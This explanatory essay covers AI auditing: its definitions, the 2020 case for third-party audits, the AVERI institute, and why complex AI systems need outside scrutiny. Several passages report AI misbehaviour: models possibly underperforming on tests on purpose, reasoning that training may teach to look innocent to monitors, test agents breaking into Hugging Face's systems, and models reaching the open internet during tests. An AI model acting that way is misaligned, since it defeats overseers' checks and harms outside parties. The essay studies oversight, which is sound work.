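# AI auditing: the case for it, and how auditing a process differs from auditing a model

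## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a structured examination of evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation that builds it, to determine whether a claim is true or whether the system or organisation meets a criterion. The auditor then reports a conclusion. The practice comes from older fields. Accountants audit company books, and firms that make drugs and medical devices routinely undergo quality audits. People who work on AI have borrowed from these fields but have not fully agreed on what "audit" means.

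As of December 2026, governments and companies have started to call for outside auditors. A new Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. There is no agreed method for auditing AI, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes the effective assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy challenge.

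### The parts of an audit

A chatbot company might publish a policy that requires staff to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and requires a named executive to sign off on the results before release. An outside firm could then check whether the company did this for its latest model.

The company is the auditee and the firm is the auditor. The policy is the criterion the auditor judges against. The evidence might be the test logs, the dated sign-off, the version number of the released model and interviews with the people who ran the tests. The auditor needs the policy to judge what it finds, and records such as the logs to check what the company says. It compares the evidence with the policy and might conclude that the tests took place, but on an earlier version of the model than the one released. It then writes a report.

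Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), audit criteria can come from published standards, an organisation's own policies and processes, and statutes and regulations, singly or in combination. For AI in particular, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts audits into ethical, legal and technical ones according to their criteria, and adds that one audit can cover all three. The choice of criteria matters because the same object can pass by one criterion and fail by another. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from environmental studies, a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes the whole time. Similarly, an AI system can pass every engineering check and still fall short of the ethical principles its maker has published.

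Audits follow much the same order in every field. In ISO's sequence, the audit team contacts the auditee, decides whether the audit is feasible, reads the documents and makes a plan. It then holds an opening meeting, collects and verifies information, and turns it into findings. Each finding concerns one point, such as a missing sign-off. The team weighs the findings together to reach a conclusion about the audit as a whole, then holds a closing meeting, writes a report and, where needed, follows up. ISO wrote the guide for management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs itself, so it suits auditing a company better than testing a neural network.

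### Two definitions, six years apart

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors define auditing as "a structured process" for assessing an organisation's "present or past behavior" for consistency with "relevant principles, regulations, or norms". The thing under examination is an organisation, and what it does or has done. A forecast of how a model will behave next year falls outside the definition. So, on a strict reading, does a measurement of the model itself. The yardstick also has to exist before the auditor arrives, whether as a set of published principles, a regulation or a norm of the field. (Norms are the slipperiest of these, since an auditor who judges by one first has to establish what it is.)

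The definition is tied to the report's central idea, the verifiable claim, which is a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. "We ran this test on this model before we released it" is a verifiable claim, while "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies. Brundage et al. expect most claims about AI development to be judged likely or unlikely rather than proven. They distinguish this from formal verification, in which a mathematical proof settles a technical claim under stated assumptions.

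*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* does not keep strictly to its own definition, though, because some of the things it suggests outsiders could audit are properties of products, such as the level of privacy protection a system guarantees or harmful biases in search engines. An older definition, which Raji and colleagues quote from a software standard of the engineering body IEEE, avoids this inconsistency by covering "software products and processes". Under that definition, the auditor independently checks whether a product or process conforms to the applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures.

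*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding definition than Brundage's earlier one. It covers only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

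They also give fixed meanings to words that others use loosely. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment is the umbrella term for either or both, and it may be rigorous or informal. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards. A researcher who spends a weekend measuring a chatbot's error rate has carried out an evaluation, and therefore an assessment, but not an audit.

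The definition includes both jobs because an auditor who does only one can miss serious problems. Suppose the chatbot company truthfully claims to have tested its model for help with biological weapons, but the test consisted of twenty easy questions. An auditor who only verified the claim would pass the company, while one who also evaluated the test against a decent standard would not. Similarly, an auditor who only evaluated the design of a testing programme could approve an excellent one that staff never ran on the model the company released.

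The larger change since 2020 is that the definition now requires privileged access to private information. In the earlier report, a company could grant a third-party auditor this access. By 2026, an examination without it no longer counts as a frontier AI audit. This excludes much existing work because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

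They also require the report to state the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, its recommendations, and an assurance level, which is how much confidence a reader can reasonably place in the conclusions. The report should also state the conditions under which the conclusions hold, because developers change their systems constantly and a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within weeks.

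Many researchers use the word more loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) defines AI audits as "structured evaluations designed to identify risks and improve transparency", which would cover almost any careful test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) shows how far loose usage has spread. It reviews work on system integration audits, which concern AI components as parts of a larger system. Most of the audits in the review had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and more than 66% were concepts or proposals. The reviewers conclude that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits, and that the two are not equivalent. The label "audit" is therefore weak evidence of what a document's writers did, and readers can learn more by looking for the auditor, the criterion and the evidence.

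### Benchmarks, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance risk losing their meaning because people often use them interchangeably.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model gets 80% of a set of virology questions right, that score alone does not show whether anybody kept a promise. But if the developer's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70%, an auditor can use the score as evidence that the safeguards were required.

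In a red-team exercise, people try to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by thinking and acting as an attacker would. For example, security specialists might spend two weeks trying to get a chatbot to do things it is meant to refuse. They aren't asked to judge whether the company followed its rules, as an auditor might be. Red-teaming and auditing can overlap, though. Bogen notes that some red teams look for unforeseen harms while others check whether a particular safeguard is adequate. Checking one safeguard against a threshold fixed in advance is fairly close to an audit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also mentions that an auditor can judge how well a company did its red-teaming.

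An impact assessment is a study of how a system may affect people. The Canadian government has made such assessments part of its directive on automated decision-making. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes a risk assessment, which estimates possible harms before launch, from an impact evaluation, which studies the system's effects on people afterwards. Either can be thorough without setting a pass-or-fail criterion for the system. An auditor might later check whether an agency carried out the required assessment.

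An audit can produce a certificate. ISO lists the certification audit as one type of third-party audit, and a company that passes one can show customers a certificate that, for example, its quality management system met a published standard. Customers learn the result, but usually very little about the evidence or how close the decision was.

### Internal and third-party auditors

The auditor in the chatbot example came from outside. In an internal audit, the auditors work for the organisation they audit. In a third-party audit, they belong to an independent external body. ISO places the second-party audit between these two, in which a customer or another outside party with an interest in a company audits that company.

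Raji and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, argued for internal audits in 2020 on the grounds of access and timing. Employees can examine a model's training data and intermediate versions before launch, when the company can still drop the product. Outside auditors at that time usually had to work through an API, which let them send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, and they tended to arrive after the product had affected users. But outsiders are more detached from the organisation's own concerns, whereas an employee who finds a serious problem a week before launch has to report it to people who want to launch.

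The two kinds of auditor have had opposite weaknesses, and the 2026 definition is meant to address this by giving an outsider something close to an insider's access. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and asks who decides which systems the assessor may examine, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the result is made public. By that test, an outside firm under a restrictive contract may be less independent than it looks. Publication is separate from independence, since a company can audit itself and publish some of the results. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists this as one form of auditing.

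Not every outside assessor is an auditor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes developers bringing in outside assessors for extra expertise, or for extra hands during a busy period of testing. These assessors may design a specialised test and run it well, but their work is less about checking the developer's safety claims.

### What an auditor can examine

An audit can examine a model, an AI system, a process or a whole organisation. Auditing a model is like testing a batch of soup for salmonella in a laboratory, while auditing a process is like visiting the kitchen to check the fridge temperatures, the cleaning records and whether the cooks wash their hands. The laboratory result applies only to that batch, whereas the visit assesses how the kitchen makes every batch. The visit can't establish whether a particular batch is safe, because a well-run kitchen can still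 produce a bad one and a filthy kitchen can produce a good one.

In a model audit, the auditor examines a trained model, or the product built on it, through its behaviour or its internal workings. An external audit of automated facial analysis, which Raji and colleagues cite, found large disparities in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The auditors could find this without knowing anything about the companies' meetings or paperwork. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes this approach, feeding a system different inputs and studying its outputs, as the narrow conception of AI auditing.

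People usually use an AI system, which is a model together with its prompts, filters, tools, data sources and monitoring. A filter may block dangerous questions that the model alone would readily answer, and a harmless model may become risky once someone connects it to a bank account. An auditor therefore has to specify whether the conclusion covers the model or the whole system, and which version.

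A process audit examines how an organisation builds, tests, decides on, releases and monitors its systems. Much of the evidence comes from records and interviews. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, and a scoring guide. The guide has separate ratings for the maturity of the process and the quality of the outcomes.

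An audit of the whole organisation covers more than how any one product is made. In a restaurant chain, the auditor would ask who at head office can overrule a kitchen manager who wants to throw out a batch. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to include information security, how the company makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. A thief can steal a model that the company never released, and tests of the public product would not reveal the weak security that made the theft possible.

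## The 2020 case for third-party auditing

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* appeared in April 2020 with 59 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google, so some of the people asking for outside scrutiny worked at companies that would have to undergo it. All 59 had contributed ideas or work, but authorship implied agreement with the whole report only for the five lead authors: Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger.

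The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from academia, industry labs and civil society discussed trust in AI development. That subject proved too broad, so the lead authors narrowed it to verifiable claims as reviewers commented on the drafts.

### Principles and claims

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that these principles bind no one and that it is often unclear what a company would have to do to follow them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has followed them, which leads to accusations of "ethics washing". Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, spoke of "a crisis of trust in AI development".

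The 2020 paper compares AI with air travel. Passengers rely on the laws, technical standards and institutions behind a plane's manufacturer, not on its advertised commitment to safety. The paper adds that recent crashes show these safeguards can fail.

Published principles still have some use. A company that publishes a code concedes that it can fairly be judged by it, and a specific code makes a breach easier to spot. The typical claims listed in the report vary in how easily they can be checked. One is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor could compare with records of who used which data. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show whether a company had kept it.

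Developers have their own reason to want claims that others can check. A company might spend three more months on safety tests if it knew its competitors would too. If it can't find out, it may skip the tests for fear of falling behind, and its competitors may do the same. The co-authors call this a "race to the bottom", and they hoped that verifiable claims would make it easier for rivals to slow down together.

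They proposed ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check, and attached a recommendation to each.

| Area | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition forms a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutions | Red-team exercises | Developers run them and share their methods |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers try paying outsiders who report faults |
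| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers reveal more about cases where systems cause or could cause harm |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies work out logging requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders support research into how and why models work |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers share and use tools that protect data and models |
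| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | Compute measurement | At least one lab measures the computing power behind a single project in detail |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Governments pay for it so that academics can check companies' claims |

Auditing differs from the other mechanisms because an auditor can also judge how well a developer carries them out, so the co-authors suggest thinking of it as a "meta-mechanism".

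### The argument in five premises

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* makes its case for auditing in a few paragraphs of prose. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People outside an AI company can't see how it develops its systems, so they can't easily check its claims.
2. AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret.
3. The same secrecy lets them avoid scrutiny.
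4. An outsider with privileged, secured access can check the claims without publishing the secrets.
5. That outsider has strong reasons to tell the truth.

If all five hold, an auditor can give a believable verdict on secret evidence, which neither the company nor an ordinary outsider can do.

The premise that outsiders can't see development was about right in 2020 for claims about what a company did, but too strong for some claims about products. AI researchers still published most of their work openly, and the report credits journalists and civil society groups with exposing biases in systems already in use. Outsiders had much less chance of learning which tests a company had run, which results had worried its staff and who had decided to go ahead anyway.

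This has probably become more true since 2020. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, and partly because developers withhold details that criminals could exploit. As systems grow more complex, their final outputs may also reveal less about how they work, and a capable model might do badly on a test on purpose.

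**Companies have good reasons for secrecy.** The 2020 report refers to commercial secrets, personal information and systems that somebody could misuse. These reasons are real, but they don't cover everything a company might prefer to keep quiet. A working method for getting past a safety filter is dangerous to publish, but the date on which staff finished the safety tests is not. The premise therefore supports auditing only for information that a company shouldn't publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier companies could and should publish more than they do.

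**Secrecy lets companies avoid scrutiny.** The report's section on auditing gives no example of a developer using confidentiality to hide a fault, but the argument doesn't depend on one. In discussing incidents, Brundage and colleagues describe a more ordinary incentive. A company that reveals an incident gets bad publicity while everyone else shares the lessons, so companies mostly report good news. An outsider who gets no answer can't tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or concealing a failed test. This hurts honest companies too. The report points out that careful developers spend more on safety, while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money.

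**Secured access is possible.** Auditing already works in finance and air travel, but the 2020 co-authors admit that nobody had established techniques for auditing AI. They hoped that technology such as the secure enclave would help with the access problem. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects the programs and data inside it even when an intruder has broken into the rest. In one experiment they cite, training a small neural network inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Both losses were small, but enclaves were then available only on general-purpose hardware, and the largest models ran on specialised chips.

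Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tested software from the privacy group OpenMined in secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The tests protected both sides' information, though only on small systems that were not in production. A simpler option is modelled on mergers, where companies let a "clean team" read confidential files under strict rules. An AI auditor could similarly work on the company's premises.

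The better an auditing arrangement protects secrets, the less of the evidence the public can see. Even with perfect security, the public would have to trust the auditor's account of that evidence, though it would not have to trust the developer as much.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that auditors can help if they have "strong reputational and professional incentives for truthfulness," but it leaves open whether AI auditors would have them. Its evidence comes from financial accounting, where firms prefer credible auditors. This evidence is reassuring as long as the client wants to be credible and has nothing to hide. A client with something to hide would do best with a lenient auditor who has a good reputation.

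In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues name Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Few companies build frontier AI, so their auditors could easily end up in the same position. To address this, Brundage and colleagues say that governments, civil society and others should hold auditors to account. They also consider licensing auditors after a standard training course, but doubt that one licence could cover so many methods and applications. A narrower licence might work, for example in adversarial machine learning, which deals with inputs designed to make a model fail. These proposals are not a worked-out system, and this premise has the least support of the five.

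### Who would audit, and who would pay

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* leaves open who should do the auditing. It could be an independent body backed by government power to police and punish. Government agencies could also do it among themselves, or private expert organisations could take it on. The paper mentions Consumer Reports, which began in 1936 as the Consumers Union, as a model for an independent organisation that examines products. It also allows for internal audits with published results, though these do nothing to reduce an organisation's incentive to judge itself favourably.

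Somebody also has to pay for the audits, whether the audited companies, the large firms in the industry or taxpayers. The co-authors leave that choice open and ask how third-party auditing could start and then grow until it sustained itself.

One possible answer was a regulatory market, which co-authors Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what regulation should achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, for-profit or non-profit. Each regulator devises its own rules and tests, and each carmaker buys the services of one regulator. To keep its licence, a regulator has to show the government that its approach achieves the required outcome. The appeal is that officials would only have to recognise an acceptable result, without needing to know how to test a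 neural network.

A 2023 restatement, *Regulatory Markets*, adds an example from banking, where a government could set numerical thresholds for consumers' access to credit. It also explains that the private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the licence already requires them to meet the government's targets. Presumably they would compete on price and convenience instead. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the government's ability to measure outcomes. Car accidents are frequent enough to measure, but a target such as "no model helps anyone build a biological weapon" might appear to be met until the first attack.

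The scheme also has to be compulsory, because otherwise the companies most in need of checking could decline to take part. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives of private regulators, assumes a government strong enough to make every company that wants to deploy advanced AI work with at least one regulator. It also considers whether the regulators would be new firms started by people leaving AI companies or existing institutions looking for more business.

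A private regulator of this kind does more than an auditor, because it writes the technical requirements as well as checking that they are met. The 2020 paper supports private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

With so much undecided, the 2020 paper recommended only that a coalition of developers, civil society organisations, policymakers and others set up a task force. The task force would study which uses of AI to audit first, how to handle sensitive intellectual property, and how far to standardise methods while the technology kept changing.

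Even a task force could run into trouble with antitrust law because it would bring competitors together, according to an appendix to the report. American courts have consistently refused to accept safety as an excuse for restraining competition. The Supreme Court, for instance, rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe. The co-authors nevertheless thought rival labs could work together lawfully if they agreed in advance on what they could share.

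### Logs and computing power

An auditor who arrives after a system's launch depends on what people recorded at the time. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* therefore calls for audit trails, which are traceable logs of the steps in a system's operation and, ideally, in its design and testing. They are similar to flight recorders, which capture several types of data every second. A full trail for an AI system would begin with the decision about what problem to solve, continue through training and testing, and remain available to investigators after an accident.

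In 2020, AI lacked detailed rules like those in IEC 61508, a safety standard that nuclear power and many other older industries require. Under rules of this kind, engineers must be able to trace a safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that checks it. An auditor can then follow any requirement through the documents and see whether it lacks a matching test. These records also serve as evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument for a claim such as "this plant is safe".

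In 2020, AI developers could already produce much of the raw material for an audit, including records of code changes, logs of training runs and copies of a model's outputs, but they had no agreed standard for what to keep. The co-authors asked standards bodies to write one with industry and academia, and to publish it free of charge. They also noted that designers of such logs have to trade completeness against efficiency and protection from tampering. That protection is important because the company under audit usually keeps the log.

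Checking a company's computing power lets an auditor rely less on the company's own account of its work. In the report's example, an auditor notices that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using on the audited project, and so uncovers unreported activities related to that project. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, for a total of one million chip-days, and reports that the project used 600,000. The auditor can ask the company to account for the other 400,000. The chips may have been serving customers, working on other research or sitting idle, but the company may also have trained a second version of the model without mentioning it.

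Accounting for a real project's computing is much messier than this. Counting operations can mislead because 8-bit calculations make different demands on hardware from 64-bit ones. Projects mix several kinds of chip, and a team that starts from an existing model builds on computing that someone else did. The co-authors recommended only that one or more labs account for a single project in great detail, and they didn't want to require comprehensive reporting from everyone.

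That pilot would not have been enough for their own example, because to find missing computing power the auditor needs a reliable figure for the whole organisation as well as for the project. A lab could measure one project perfectly while leaving another out of its records. Since the report, Brundage and colleagues have continued to describe compute accounting as technically hard, and they expect auditors will have to take companies' figures on trust except in the more demanding audits.

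### Behaviour and attributes

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines auditing in terms of an organisation's behaviour, but introduces it to solve a different problem, which is that "claims about system attributes may not be easily verified".

The report suggests auditing both the attributes of AI systems and the behaviour of the companies that develop them, which require different evidence. To check a system's privacy protection, an auditor could try to extract personal data from it. The extent and methods of a company's safety testing are behaviour, and an auditor would need access to its test plans, logs and staff to check them. The sources of a company's data and labour are also part of its behaviour, and the finished model might contain no sign of them. In the terms used here, the suggestions include both model audits and process audits without separating them.

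They had a reason for combining the two. Their glossary defines an AI system as a software process that runs on hardware "under the direction of humans operating in some institutional context". They warn that focusing on the software, the hardware or the institution alone could give a flawed picture of the whole. If the institution is part of the system, its behaviour is one of the system's attributes, so there is no mismatch.

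This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it doesn't help an auditor decide what to do in practice. A self-driving car company might claim that its cars brake in time for pedestrians and also that its engineers tested every software update before release. The first claim could be true and the second false, if an untested update happened to work. An auditor who reported only that "the system" had passed would hide the difference. Of the supporting mechanisms, audit trails mostly help with claims about what a company did, while interpretability helps with claims about the model. The co-authors expected interpretability to become a key part of audits in sensitive fields.

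### Three limits

The conclusion of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives three reasons why verifiable claims can't guarantee responsible behaviour, and all of them apply to auditing.

Narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but people usually care more about the general ones. An auditor can confirm that a chatbot answered fewer than a fifth of a set of virology questions correctly, but most people want to know whether the chatbot is safe, which is much harder to confirm. Companies may therefore be tempted to collect favourable verdicts on narrow claims and let the public infer the general ones.

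A claim that could be verified may still go unverified, because consumers, citizens and policymakers often don't demand the evidence. The 2020 paper gives the example of people who say they care about privacy but choose a product for its convenience or brand. It adds that the public shouldn't bear the burden of demanding proof.

Finally, proof that a developer misled people may change nothing, because the marginalised communities that often suffer most from harmful technology often lack the political power to resist it. The co-authors look to regulation to address this, since it could require developers to provide evidence and could restrict some uses of AI altogether. The five premises lead only to a believable verdict, which someone with power must still act on.

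### From the task force to AVERI

When the report came out, OpenAI announced that it would be "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", but did not specify which. It is unclear whether anyone set up the task force. Third-party assessment grew anyway, but not in the organised way the report had recommended. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist as of December 2025. Participation in third-party assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and assessors usually worked under confidential contracts drawn up case by case.

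Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) the following year, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI launched publicly on 15 January, when Brundage and colleagues also published their paper. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage traces the institute's vision partly to the 2020 report, including the link the report made between auditing and competitive races.

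AVERI is a non-profit think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. It studies how auditing could work, builds tools for auditors and argues for policies that would create demand for audits. AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, which may be the nearest thing to the old task force. Its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard" that needs a more ambitious and detailed successor.

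The question of who pays applies to the institute too. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried". Brundage says the other donors include foundations, investors and an AI insurance business, and that none provides most of the money. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered the institute free use of their models. These arrangements show how hard it is to work on frontier AI without some help from the companies that build it, though they don't show that AVERI lacks independence.

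The January 2026 paper keeps most of the 2020 argument and fills in parts it left open. Brundage and colleagues now favour private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments could hire and retain enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want any single institution to have too much power over AI. They also give more reasons for companies to accept audits, since a good result could help them win customers and get insurance. This addresses the earlier worry that nobody would demand the evidence. They are still undecided about how auditors should be paid, and they urge research into alternatives to companies paying their own auditors.

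Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) are clearer than the 2020 report about what to audit. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, they discuss AVERI's case for shifting attention from individual models to the organisations that build them. This shift brings auditing closer to the 2020 definition, though auditors would still test models as part of the work.

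## Why complex systems need audits, and why complexity makes audits hard

The 2020 argument for auditing depends mainly on AI companies' secrecy, and it would be much weaker if they published all their records. Complexity is a separate reason for audits, because someone who can see every part of a system may still be unable to tell what it will do. Anyone with a one-kilogram weight can check a kitchen scale, but there is no such test for a chatbot, and even the engineers who built it can't work out its answers by reading its code.

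### What complexity hides

A programmer who writes tax software types in the tax rate, so an inspector can find that line and check it. A chatbot has no such line for refusing a dangerous request. Its refusals depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's answers score well. Outsiders have to infer the model's behavior from examples, and they can try only a small sample of the possible questions.

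A finished model may also show no sign of mistakes in its training. The AI developer Anthropic found that it had accidentally let some models' written reasoning influence their scores during training. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, but a model scored on its reasoning may learn to make it look innocent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's estimates that the error affected 5.1% of training episodes for one model and between 0.2% and 2.7% for several others. Anthropic had earlier believed that it had removed almost every source of the error, but it then found more.

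The components around a model can fail even when the model itself doesn't change. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters, along with the logs that would have recorded suspicious messages. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. A customer who tested the filters on the public chatbot during those eleven months would have learned nothing about the contractors' platforms.

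Developers also change their systems often, and Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors frequently get no access to the new version. Outsiders may not even know which version they are using, because a company can send some of a product's users to one model and the rest to another at the same time. Documents go out of date too. Anthropic's latest risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz remarks that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

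Many teams and suppliers share responsibility for a system, and outsiders rarely know who does what. For example, outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors who had unfiltered access. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

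### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that a company uses but doesn't sell, because they can't query them. Mills (2026) reports for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can release these models safely, and that staff have debated whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

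Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so readers can't check how wide the gap is. Some public evidence supports the report, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

A company can depend on an unreleased model in its daily work without having a complete picture of the risks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. The Next Web adds that the model had not been through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its risk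 assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

A model can have effects outside the company that develops it even before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because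 it sells evaluations and wants to do more of its work inside companies, but the point about timing holds regardless.

### From complexity to auditing

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system is safe enough to use. The system's behaviour comes from training and depends on the components around the model, so studying the design isn't enough. Somebody has to test the system as people use it, read the logs and ask staff how they run it. The hospital lacks the access to do this, and probably the skill and time too. The developer has all three, but it has a product to sell, and even its well-meaning staff can overlook a serious fault. The best person to examine the evidence is therefore a third-party auditor, someone with access and skill who didn't build the system and doesn't profit from its release.

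This argument applies even if the developer is honest. For most of the eleven months, nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the missing filters. An outsider who didn't share the staff's assumptions might have asked about the contractors' platforms. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, which finds that members of close teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. They add that an auditor who works with several companies can compare them and pass on good practices.

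One weakness of the argument is that outsiders also start out knowing less than the engineers. A small team that visits for a few months may overlook a fault that any experienced employee would have spotted. The argument therefore supports using an outside auditor in addition to the company's own checks. It also leaves open whether some other arrangement could work better or cost less.

### Four alternatives

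Companies should publish everything that is safe to publish. Disclosure costs less than an audit and lets thousands of people look for faults. It has worked at least once, since Anthropic started looking for its own test failures only after OpenAI disclosed one. But readers need time and expertise to use what a company publishes. Mowshowitz read the August risk report closely and was glad to have it, but put the documents at 186 pages and found many of their claims hard to evaluate as an outsider.

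A company also can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the contractors' platforms, and the company has since revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". An auditor might have missed the platforms too, but could at least have asked for a list of every place where the models ran. Disclosure gives auditors and the public more information, but it can't replace questions that the company did not think to ask itself.

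One approach is to make companies pay for the harm they cause, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to understand its systems. The developer knows most about the risks, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions. This could work quite well for a case like Hugging Face, where the victim is identifiable and the loss is limited.

Liability works less well for very large harms, because no company can pay out more than it owns and compensation can't reverse a harm such as an epidemic. Complexity also makes it hard to prove what caused the harm. If a chatbot's faulty advice injures somebody, the cause might lie in the model, a filter or a customer's own software, and the logs that could be used to find it belong to the companies involved. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care for using frontier AI is still unsettled and that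 some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether.

Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Audits and liability can support each other, since a company that acted on an auditor's findings can more easily argue that it took reasonable care than one that ignored them.

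The most direct way to deal with complexity is to build simpler systems that people can understand. A bank that can predict loan defaults almost as well with a ten-line scoring rule as with a neural network should probably use the rule, because an inspector can read it in a minute. But people want general-purpose AI for tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, such as writing software or proving theorems. Interpretability researchers are trying to make the larger models used for such tasks understandable.

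Even if interpretability succeeded completely, it would deal with only one source of complexity. The contractors' platforms lost their filters because of one setting in ordinary software, and that would still have happened if Anthropic had understood every number in its model. Interpretability would make an auditor's work easier, but someone would still have to check the rest of the system.

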